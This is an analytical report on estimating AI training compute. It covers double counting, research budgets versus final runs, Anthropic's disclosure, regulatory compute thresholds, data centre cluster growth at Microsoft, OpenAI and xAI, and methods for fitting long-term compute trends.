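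When a developer continues pretraining an existing model on more text, the ordinary formula gives the added compute from the number of extra tokens. However, adding up the totals for several releases can count the same training more than once. Suppose a company trains a base model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then releases three versions, each built on the last with another 10²⁵. The correct totals for the three versions are 7, 8 and 9 × 10²⁵. These add up to 24 × 10²⁵, but the company used only 9 × 10²⁵, because the sum counts the base model's training three times and the first two rounds of continued pretraining more than once.

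A model can also benefit from compute used to train or run other models. Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating this text took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, so its results depend on the larger model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute.

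Conventions differ on which compute to count. Epoch AI counts pretraining and later training but not the compute used to generate synthetic data. The EU's AI Act counts it, but President Biden's executive order on AI, no longer in force, did not. Most rules leave out the teacher model's compute in distillation. The Frontier Model Forum would also exclude versions of a model that the developer tried and discarded. These choices can change a total by tens of percent, or by much more for distillation, so two different figures for the same model may both be right.

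### Why a company's chips are not its training run

The worst overestimates come from assuming that a company uses all its chips to train its best-known model. Drawing on press reports of figures shown to investors, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and nearly $2 billion on running models for users. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

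At $2 an hour, OpenAI's $5 billion research budget would rent 2.5 billion H100-hours, enough for 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 16 bits and 40% utilisation. For GPT-4.5, the largest OpenAI model of that period, Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, which gives 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the same precision and utilisation. Treating the whole budget as one run would therefore have overestimated GPT-4.5's training compute by at least a factor of six.

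Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. Three companies are a small sample, and each percentage has a wide margin of error. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of the arithmetic is probably larger than their share of the spending.

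### Testing the estimates: Anthropic's disclosure

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders seldom learn how far off their estimates were. Anthropic made an exception on 4 December 2026, when it disclosed that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan added that many had used considerably less. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude.

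One of those outsiders was Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed compute estimates on LessWrong. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models, Anthropic's large models of 2025 and early 2026, initially took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In the discussion that backslashN started, Nesov cut the guess to about a quarter of that. The table shows both versions. The two totals in each column come from the two standard formulas, assuming the hardware ran for 90 days at 40% utilisation.

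| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Total from parameters and tokens | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Computing power used | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
| Precision | 8 bits | 16 bits |
| Total from chips and time | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ |

The two methods agree in both columns, but the first column was at least three times too high if these models are among the "most". The agreement could not rule out such an error, because Nesov had chosen the inputs to fit one another. Llama 3 was a better test because Meta had published the inputs.

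Nesov also reasoned from prices. A model with more active parameters costs more to run, so Nesov could estimate its size from its price and a guess at the company's profit margin. If developers keep the number of tokens per parameter fixed, compute rises with the square of the model's size, so a quarter of the compute means half the parameters. But a model half the size would have cost too little to run to explain the price Anthropic charged, unless it used the chips very inefficiently. Nesov therefore made the correction by assuming somewhat fewer parameters, fewer tokens per parameter, less efficient running and 16-bit training. Other combinations would also fit, because Anthropic gave only an upper limit.

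On Nesov's reading of "most", Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Opus 5.0 possibly did too. Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable lines, could have used more, as could Opus 5.5. Nesov assumes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.0. He also suggests that Opus 4.8 may have been partly distilled from the larger Mythos 5. If so, its own training compute could be below 10²⁶ FLOP even though its abilities depended on a larger run.

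The disclosure also does not cover unreleased models or other companies. McCandlish said that Anthropic does not know its competitors' figures but believes its own training is more efficient. The estimate for Grok 4 therefore still stands, and dividing every outside estimate by four would be a mistake.

### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need closer attention. The EU's AI Act puts extra requirements on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a group that includes those above 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, a law on the developers of the most advanced models, uses 10²⁶. Here is where several models stand:

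| Model | Training FLOP | Basis | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Outside estimate | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 2 × 10²⁵ | Calculated from cost | Probably | No |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Published by Meta | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 models | about 7 × 10²⁵ | Nesov's revised guess | Probably | Probably not |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ | Calculated from chips and time | Yes | Probably |
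| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate | Yes | Probably |

Outside estimates are too rough to show whether a training run near a threshold exceeded it. If an estimate of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be wrong by a factor of 3, the true figure could be on either side of 10²⁶. Regulators need the developer's own records and a clear rule on what to count. A model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and RL would exceed 10²⁶ if generating synthetic data added another quarter and the rule counted it.

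A larger problem is that a rule limited to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would miss the record-setting Claude models below that threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish said this had already happened with an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10²⁶ a starting point.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations aimed mainly at the US federal government. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of that size costs about $14 million, so the lower threshold alone could cover many small companies. The proposal therefore covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other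 developers, because efficient training has kept many of Anthropic's models under the present threshold.

The number of models above each compute threshold is hard to predict. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Anthropic's statement shows that a leading developer can release a series of models without adding many to the count, but it does not refute the projection for 2026, since other companies' totals are mostly unknown.

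Some defenders of compute thresholds intend them as a first filter for choosing which models to test, not as a measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) takes this view, and argues for updating the thresholds and adding other measures over time. Epoch AI and its co-writers point out that developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training starts and auditors can check it afterwards, whereas a benchmark score is available only once the model exists. For a filter, missing a dangerous model is worse than testing a harmless one, which favours the lower threshold.

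Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would instead regulate large AI developers as companies. They argue that training compute quickly becomes a poor guide to what a model can do, partly because that increasingly also depends on the software around the model and the compute used to run it. Anthropic's proposal partly follows this approach by including tests of revenue and spending. Anthropic also says that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, since the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. But both approaches would miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

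A compute threshold gets harder to enforce as it is lowered. On LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 33,000 H100s for 90 days, drawing nearly 50 megawatts of IT power. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP over the same period takes about 3,300 chips and 5 megawatts, which would be much harder to spot from a satellite.

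## Comparing one generation of clusters with the next

In November 2025, Scott Guthrie, the head of Microsoft's cloud and AI business, showed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel around Fairwater 2, a new data centre near Atlanta. "We've tried to 10x the training capacity every 18 to 24 months," Guthrie says in Patel's *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. He says the new site effectively has ten times the capacity OpenAI used to train GPT-5.

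That pace is 3.2× to 4.6× a year. The comparison with GPT-5 is harder to use because Guthrie did not say which quantity grew tenfold, what GPT-5 used, which precision the figure was based on, or when the whole site would be running.

### What "ten times GPT-5" could mean

"Training capacity" most naturally means the peak speed of the chips available for one run. A cluster ten times as fast gives a model ten times the compute only if the run lasts as long and uses the chips as efficiently. Guthrie also said the building had almost as many optical network parts as all of Microsoft's cloud had two and a half years earlier, but a count of parts cannot be converted into speed.

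Guthrie declined to say how many racks of servers the building holds. Its power gives an estimate. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025), in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, put each Fairwater chip building at about 300 MW. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* gives about 140 kilowatts for a rack of 72 chips. Then:

300,000 kW ÷ 140 kW ≈ 2,140 racks

2,140 × 72 ≈ 154,000 chips ≈ 390,000 H100e

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) has almost the same figure, 388,000 H100e, for the first pair of buildings, and 769,000 for the site after a second pair opened in June 2026. Dividing by ten gives the size of the GPT-5 cluster that the claim implies, in H100s at 16-bit precision:

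| What Guthrie was counting | New chips at 16 bits | New chips at 8 bits | New chips at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of buildings | 39,000 | 78,000 | 155,000 |
| Whole site | 77,000 | 154,000 | 308,000 |

The columns to the right compare the new chips at low precision with GPT-5's at 16 bits, which makes the new cluster look more powerful by comparison. Microsoft does advertise 4-bit arithmetic as a way to get more operations from Fairwater's chips. But the reading that implies 308,000 H100s is very unlikely, because that would have been more than half of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025. The other readings are all possible, and they differ by a factor of four.

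Guthrie may also have been thinking of more than one site. Microsoft is linking Fairwater 2 to a neighbouring building and to its Wisconsin data centres. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Patel that the goal is to combine their computing power for a large training job, but that Microsoft would also use the buildings for inference and for generating data. A single training run may therefore get much less than the full capacity.

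Epoch AI believes the first two buildings were running by mid-October 2025, but one section seen on the tour still had no servers. A dataset should record at most 388,000 H100e for late 2025 and should not record 769,000 until June 2026.

### Why GPT-5 is a low starting point

According to Transformer, each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Continuing that pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5's pretraining, but Epoch AI estimated that it used less compute than GPT-4.5's. This was because chips were scarce and OpenAI's researchers had found more efficient ways to improve a model after pretraining.

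OpenAI's data on pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text, provide some indirect support for this. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, while GPT-4.5 did better. Loss depends on data and methods as well as compute, so we cannot use it to determine how many operations GPT-5 took. But we would expect more improvement if OpenAI had greatly increased pretraining compute over those years.

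The choice of starting point matters more than most of the other details. Suppose OpenAI trained a model for 100 days on Fairwater 2's first pair of buildings, at 16 bits and 40% utilisation:

388,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

| Compared with | Training FLOP | The new run is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.15 × 10²⁵ | 62× |
| GPT-5, if it took 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 27× |
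| GPT-5, if it took 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 13× |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.4× to 11× |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.7× |

The GPT-5 compute totals are illustrative, since OpenAI has not published a figure. The best baseline for measuring growth at the frontier is the largest earlier run, regardless of who trained it. A run that used ten times as much compute as GPT-5 could still be less than three times as large as the previous record.

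### OpenAI's clusters from 2020 to 2026

A longer sequence of clusters tests Guthrie's stated pace better. The table uses peak 16-bit speeds throughout, and its last two columns show how much of each step came from more chips and how much from faster chips.

| Cluster | Chips | Speed in FLOP/s | Total growth | More chips | Faster chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, for GPT-3 | 10,000 V100s | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | | | |
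| 2022, for GPT-4 | 24,000 A100s | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ | 6× | 2.4× | 2.5× |
| 2024 class | 100,000 H100s | 9.9 × 10¹⁹ | 13× | 4.2× | 3.2× |
| 2026, Abilene | 400,000 GB200-class chips | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 10× | 4.0× | 2.5× |

The two causes multiply. For the step from 2022 to 2024:

(100,000 ÷ 24,000) × (0.99 ÷ 0.312) = 4.2 × 3.2 ≈ 13

That is 0.62 orders of magnitude from more chips and 0.50 from faster ones, so adding chips accounts for 55% of the increase. It accounts for 60% of the increase from 2024 to 2026. Separating the two is useful because they have different limits. More chips require more money, buildings and electricity, while faster chips depend on Nvidia and its suppliers.

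Newer chips are faster partly because they are bigger. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI is targeting 50 million 'H100 equivalent' AI GPUs* lists one large piece of silicon in each H100 and two in each Blackwell chip. Counted in pieces of silicon instead of chips, the step to Abilene is eight times as many pieces, each only 1.26 times as fast. The total increase is still tenfold, but much less of it comes from better silicon. Each newer chip also needs more power. From the GPT-4 cluster to Abilene, power rose from roughly 20–25 MW to 824 MW while speed rose 133-fold, so speed per watt rose three- to fourfold.

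The chip counts are not equally reliable. Microsoft itself disclosed the 10,000 V100s, while outside estimates for GPT-4 range from 20,000 to 25,000 A100s. One clue is an October 2026 eBay listing for 19,200 A100s from a former Microsoft supercomputer. Lockwood, who collects Microsoft's statements about these machines, thinks the chips may have come from Microsoft's Iowa cluster. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put that cluster at about 25,000 A100s but associate it with GPT-3.5.

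The 2024 row describes a class of cluster that several companies were building, and OpenAI may not have had one of that size that year. Its main site then was in Arizona, where Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Microsoft eventually installed about 130,000 chips in four buildings, but Microsoft filled two of those buildings with GB200s in 2025. If OpenAI had 50,000 H100s in one cluster at the end of 2024, the steps before and after would be 6.6× and 20× instead of 13× and 10×, but the growth from 2022 to 2026 would be the same. Growth over the whole period is safer to quote than growth in one step, because a wrong figure in the middle of a sequence can make growth appear to slow down or speed up when it didn't.

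The growth rate also depends on the dates. Microsoft delivered the GPT-4 cluster sometime in 2022, and Abilene probably reached 400,000 chips around the beginning of November 2026. The interval is therefore 47 to 58 months. A 133-fold increase is 2.13 orders of magnitude, so the speed grew tenfold every 22 to 27 months. This is at the slow end of Guthrie's range or a little slower. Growth from GPT-3's cluster to GPT-4's was slower still, at sixfold in about two years.

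### A shark, an orca and a whale

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had made a vaguer comparison in May 2024. According to Lockwood's collection, he said the GPT-3 supercomputer was as big as a shark, the GPT-4 one as big as an orca, and the system Microsoft had "just deployed" as big as a whale. Many people took this as a hint about the size of the next model.

Scott's comparison of the clusters to a shark, an orca and a whale shows their order and little else. A great white shark weighs about a tonne, an orca around five and a blue whale more than 100, so the steps would be about 5× and 20× by weight, but closer to 1.5× and 3.5× by length. Scott did not say which kind of whale he meant, and a humpback would reduce the last step by weight to about 6×. The orca cluster was in fact about six times as fast as the shark cluster. This is close to the ratio of the animals' weights,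 but only by coincidence, so it does not justify estimating the next cluster's speed from the weight of a blue whale.

Scott also left out the number of chips, their type and how many were running. But an earlier test gives a firm lower limit on the new system's speed. By November 2023, Microsoft had tested Eagle, a part of the system with 14,400 H100s. Those chips had a peak of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at 16 bits, almost twice the speed of the GPT-4 cluster. Mark Russinovich, another Microsoft executive, called Eagle a "tiny fraction" of the whole.

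At the same conference, Russinovich said that Microsoft had built "30x the size of our AI infrastructure since November", or five of those supercomputers every month. Lockwood concludes that this means 30 times Eagle, since five a month for six months makes 30. That would be equivalent to adding 432,000 H100s across all of Microsoft's data centres, rather than building a single cluster 30 times as fast as an older one. Russinovich also said that ordinary clusters have 1,000 to 2,000 servers, but Lockwood thinks he meant chips. A server holds eight chips, so if Lockwood is right, Russinovich's figure makes those clusters eight times too large.

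### How much of Abilene trained GPT-6 Astra

By the end of 2026, Abilene was about ten times as fast as the 2024 class of clusters, but OpenAI's largest disclosed run used only part of it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company trained Astra there on more than 100,000 chips, in its largest run so far. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips.

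At 16 bits, 100,000 of these chips have a peak of 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is 2.5 times the peak of 100,000 H100s, entirely because each chip is faster. Matching Astra with the completed site would overestimate the speed of its cluster by a factor of four.

The run's total is less certain. With 90 to 120 days of training at 40% utilisation, the hardware formula gives 0.8 to 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 36 to 48 times GPT-4. At 8 bits and 35% utilisation, it gives 1.4 to 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 63 to 84 times GPT-4. Astra may therefore have come close to the earlier hundredfold increase per GPT generation, but it came three and a half years after GPT-4. Josh You of Epoch AI had told Transformer that a hundredfold increase every two years was unrealistic, because capacity would have to grow tenfold a year. A hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, as capacity would have to grow about fivefold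 a year.

Infobae, which gave the 90 to 120 days, also put the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. The cost cannot confirm the duration because it is the same estimate converted to dollars. Running 100,000 chips costs $540 million for 90 days at $2.50 per chip-hour, and about $1 billion for 120 days at $3.50. Infobae gave no source for the duration.

Reports of the chip count also contained a much larger error. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had used "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". PC Gamer's headline correctly gives the number as 100,000 chips, but its article describes them as server racks. Each rack holds 72 chips, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million, 18 times what the whole Abilene site can hold. At 140 kilowatts per rack, they would draw 14 gigawatts.

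Huang also said that OpenAI's next model would need 400,000 chips, but he gave no date. If they are the same kind of chip, speed would increase fourfold, entirely because there would be more chips. The number matches the complete Abilene site. Infobae calculates that 400,000 chips would fill about 5,556 racks and draw roughly 1.2 gigawatts with cooling, the campus's planned capacity.

### xAI's clusters and the Grok models

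xAI's sequence grew at a similar pace, through a different mix of steps. In 2024, Elon Musk said that Grok 2 had taken about 20,000 H100s to train and that Grok 3 would need 100,000. Since the chips were the same, that fivefold step came entirely from buying more of them. xAI then doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips with little change in speed per chip. By July 2025 it had added 30,000 GB200s, and Tom's Hardware reported that the company was using the whole mixture to train Grok.

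The models' training compute grew less than the speed of the clusters. Outside estimates are about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, an increase of 1.7×, while the speed of Colossus at least doubled. Each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three or more, so the ratio between the models is very uncertain. The Grok 3 estimate is at least consistent with the hardware, since 100,000 H100s running at 16 bits and 40% utilisation would reach it in 88 days.

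In late November 2026, Colossus 2 was about 15 times as fast as the original Colossus with its 100,000 H100s. It had about 580,000 Blackwell chips, 5.8 times as many, and each was 2.5 times as fast. xAI started the first Colossus in the second half of 2024, so speed grew at a rate of about tenfold every two years, close to OpenAI's pace. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much of this increase has gone into training a model, because the largest public estimate of training compute for any Grok model is still the one for Grok 4.

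Comparing a target with the compute a company already has can reveal errors in units. In July 2025 Musk wanted xAI to have the equivalent of 50 million H100s within five years, which Tom's Hardware converted to 50 exaFLOP/s. But the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus already provided 99 exaFLOP/s. One H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so 50 million do 5 × 10²², or 50,000 exaFLOP/s. The conversion used the wrong unit prefix, which made the target 1,000 times too small.

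### Were Fairwater and Abilene finished on time?

How long a site takes to build depends on whether "finished" means that the walls are up, the first chips are working or the whole site is running. The table measures from the first clearing of land on each site, using Epoch AI's dates.

| Milestone | Land clearing | Running | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, first building | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 |
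| Abilene, all eight buildings | May 2024 | November 2026 (estimate) | 29 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, first pair | April 2023 | October 2025 | 30 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, both pairs | April 2023 | June 2026 | 38 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, first building | July 2023 | April to June 2026 | 33 to 35 |

Abilene missed its mid-2026 schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* reported in March 2026 that two buildings were running and the other six were due by mid-year. Later that month, WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion after OpenAI* (2026) gave the due date as the end of the year. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that two more buildings were running by late May. In September, Oracle, which owns the chips, said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW.

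The date for the last two buildings is less certain. Epoch AI estimated 1 November from their appearance in satellite images in March and the time an earlier building took from the same stage. Oracle has given no date for them. Excluding them, the confirmed capacity is 764,000 H100e, or 7.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16 bits. The increase from 100,000 H100s is therefore 7.6× using confirmed figures and 10× using estimated ones.

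Epoch AI was also too optimistic. In November 2025, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Abilene would reach 1 gigawatt of total power, including cooling, in July 2026. With Epoch AI's factor of about 1.3 for cooling and other equipment, six buildings need around 800 MW and eight need 1,070 MW, so Abilene would have passed 1 gigawatt in November, four months late. It also forecast that Fairwater Atlanta would be at about 1 gigawatt in March. That site's second pair of buildings opened in June, and its total is still only about 830 MW by the same calculation.

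Microsoft's first Fairwater building in Wisconsin became operational in stages. Nadella announced in April 2026 that it was coming online ahead of schedule, though ServerNews noted in *Глава Microsoft пообещал досрочно ввести в эксплуатацию самый мощный в мире ИИ* that it was unclear whether the building was ready for use. Epoch AI counts all 446,000 H100e from the date of that announcement. But in May, Microsoft told NBC 26 that it had begun only limited operations and had no exact date for full ones (*Microsoft begins limited operations at first Wisconsin data center facility*). In June, it declared the building finished, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online 'world's most powerful supercomputer' in Mount Pleasant* (2026).

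Published dates for the second Wisconsin building differ by at least ten months. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) projects February 2027, while ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* gives 2028. The figure for the end of 2027 is therefore 889,000 H100e using the first date and 446,000 using the second. It is better to run the forecast with both figures and see whether the result changes.

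Old figures for a site can remain in use after it grows. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* includes a top five based on Epoch AI's data but leaves out Abilene, which is second only to Colossus 2 in Epoch AI's November estimate. The list probably used Epoch AI's figure from before September, 509,000 H100e, which was too low for the top five.

Planned buildings at a site can also pass from one company to another. OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene in March 2026, partly because power would not be available for about a year, by which time Nvidia would be selling a newer generation of chips. Microsoft then took over two planned buildings next door. WTOP News reports 2.1 gigawatts for all ten buildings, but that total combines the capacity of two rival companies. OpenAI's eight buildings have about 1.2 gigawatts.

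### From a new cluster to a released model

A model trained in a new building comes out months after the building is ready. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that filling the first building with about 50,000 chips took three months. The second building was running in late December, bringing the site to about 100,000 chips. On 12 March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was training a model there that he hoped would be the world's best, according to *GPT 6*, a timeline of statements about OpenAI's plans. Astra came out on 3 September.

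The timeline assumes Altman meant GPT-6, but he could have meant GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had trained at Abilene by late April, according to CalcSnippets. If he meant GPT-6, the two buildings available in March held almost exactly the number of chips OpenAI later gave for Astra. The model reached the public about eight months after the second building opened and 19 months after President Trump announced Stargate.

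Because of these delays, a comparison should use the same kind of date for both clusters, either when each started running or when the model trained on it was released. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and three months later Guthrie showed off Fairwater 2, which supposedly had ten times the capacity of the cluster used to train GPT-5. The three-month gap understates how long that growth took, because GPT-5 came out long after OpenAI had built the hardware for it, while no model trained at Fairwater 2 had yet been released.

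If OpenAI had all 400,000 chips at Abilene in November 2026 and again took eight months from full capacity to release, the first model trained on the whole site would appear around July 2027. A longer run, more safety testing or using some of the chips for inference would delay the release.

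## Measuring the growth trend over a decade

The growth rate between two clusters or two models depends heavily on which two an analyst picks. A trend fitted to many models is steadier, and most forecasts of AI compute start from such a trend. But published growth rates for training compute since 2010 still range from 2.3× to 11.5× a year. Most of that spread comes from differences in which models researchers counted and which years they covered, and much less comes from errors in the estimates for single models.

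### How to fit a trend

The researcher collects models with estimated training compute, decides which of them count, and then finds the straight line that best fits the logarithm of compute against release date:

log₁₀ (training FLOP) = a + b × years

Taking logarithms turns steady exponential growth into a straight line. Its slope b is the growth in orders of magnitude per year, so the yearly multiple is 10 to the power b. Logarithms also give a factor-of-three error the same weight in a small model as in a large one. Without them, the newest one or two models would almost entirely determine the fitted trend.

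Here is a small example. Each of these five models was about the largest known when it came out.

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | log₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 23.48 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 25.30 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 25.70 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 26.48 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 26.70 |

The least-squares line rises 0.63 orders of magnitude a year, which means compute grew 10^0.63 = 4.3× a year and doubled every 5.7 months. The line is fitted to only five models, so a bad estimate for the one at the end changes the growth rate considerably. If Grok 4 took a third of the estimated compute, the rate falls to 3.8× a year, and if it took three times as much, the rate rises to 4.8×.

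Larger samples help, but the researcher must then decide which models count as the frontier: every notable model, those among the five or ten largest when released, or only those that set a record. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) warn in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* against fitting a line to record-setting models, because a few unusually expensive projects can dominate the fit.

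The growth rate may also have changed partway through the period. To test for this, researchers fit a kinked line and compare it with the straight one. The kinked line always fits at least as closely, so they need a score that penalises its extra parameters. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower is better.

Researchers usually find the margin of error with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, fit the line again, and repeat this about a thousand times. The middle 90% of the slopes is the 90% confidence interval. Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 each time, because they expected most of their estimates to be right within a factor of two.

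However, the bootstrap cannot account for models whose compute nobody could estimate, or for errors that change over time. If every estimate were double the true value, the line would move up but its slope would stay the same. But if the estimates were accurate in 2020 and had drifted to double the true value by 2025, true growth of 4.35× a year would look like 5×.

### Doubling every 3.4 months

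OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. That is growth of 2^(12 ÷ 3.4) = 11.5× a year, which OpenAI rounded to ten times. The sample was 15 systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image recogniser, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the game-playing systems that DeepMind announced in late 2017. OpenAI looked for well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate it.

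OpenAI gave its figures in petaflop/s-days, a unit found in older sources. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI estimated that training AlexNet took 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by counting the operations in the model, and 0.0058 from the two GPUs and five or six days used for training. Both are about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, compute rose more than 300,000-fold in 61 months. OpenAI's measurement of this growth was sound for its period. OpenAI aimed to estimate each system's compute within a factor of two or three. Even if the two end points were each wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions, the doubling time would still be between 2.9 and 4.1 months. Sevilla and colleagues later fitted 31 models from almost the same years and found a doubling time of 3.7 months.

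### How far the 2018 rate overshoots GPT-4

Projecting the trend forward was another matter. AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 × 5 × 10¹⁷ = 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 65 months after it:

65 ÷ 3.4 = 19.1 doublings ≈ 570,000×

1.5 × 10²³ × 570,000 ≈ 8.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the projection of 8.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP is more than 4,000 times too high. Starting from AlexNet instead of AlphaGo Zero gives 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is still about 3,500 times too high. A run of 8.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 28 million H100s for 90 days, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. That is more computing power than all the AI chips the world had bought by the end of 2025.

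The starting point accounts for a little under half of the overshoot, measured in orders of magnitude. At 5× a year, a projection from AlphaGo Zero still gives 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for March 2023, which is 46 times the actual figure. The same rate from AlexNet gives 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within a factor of two of the actual figure. AlphaGo Zero was far above the trend line. It learned by playing against itself, and most of its compute went into simulating games to produce training data.

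The rest comes from the growth rate. Between 2012 and 2017, developers went from using one or two chips to using hundreds or more, which they could do cheaply. OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 had cost single-digit millions of dollars. It said that cost would eventually limit growth, but that "absolute limits remain far away" because the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. But if the hardware for the largest run cost $5 million in late 2017 and computing power per dollar improved by 1.35× a year, compute growth of 11.5× a year would have raised the cost to a trillion dollars by the middle of 2023.

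Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth would soon become unaffordable. Growth at that rate had stopped by 2021. In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) added newer models to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used in the largest run had doubled less than once in three years, while the trend implied about ten doublings. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

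It would also have been a mistake to read that as the end of rapid growth, because GPT-4 took more than 60 times as much compute as GPT-3.

### Three eras and two speeds

Sevilla and colleagues had a much larger dataset of 123 notable models from 1952 to early 2022. They removed a handful with unusually little compute and divided the others into eras.

| Models | Number | Doubling time | Growth per year |
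|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| Regular-scale, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Large-scale, late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |

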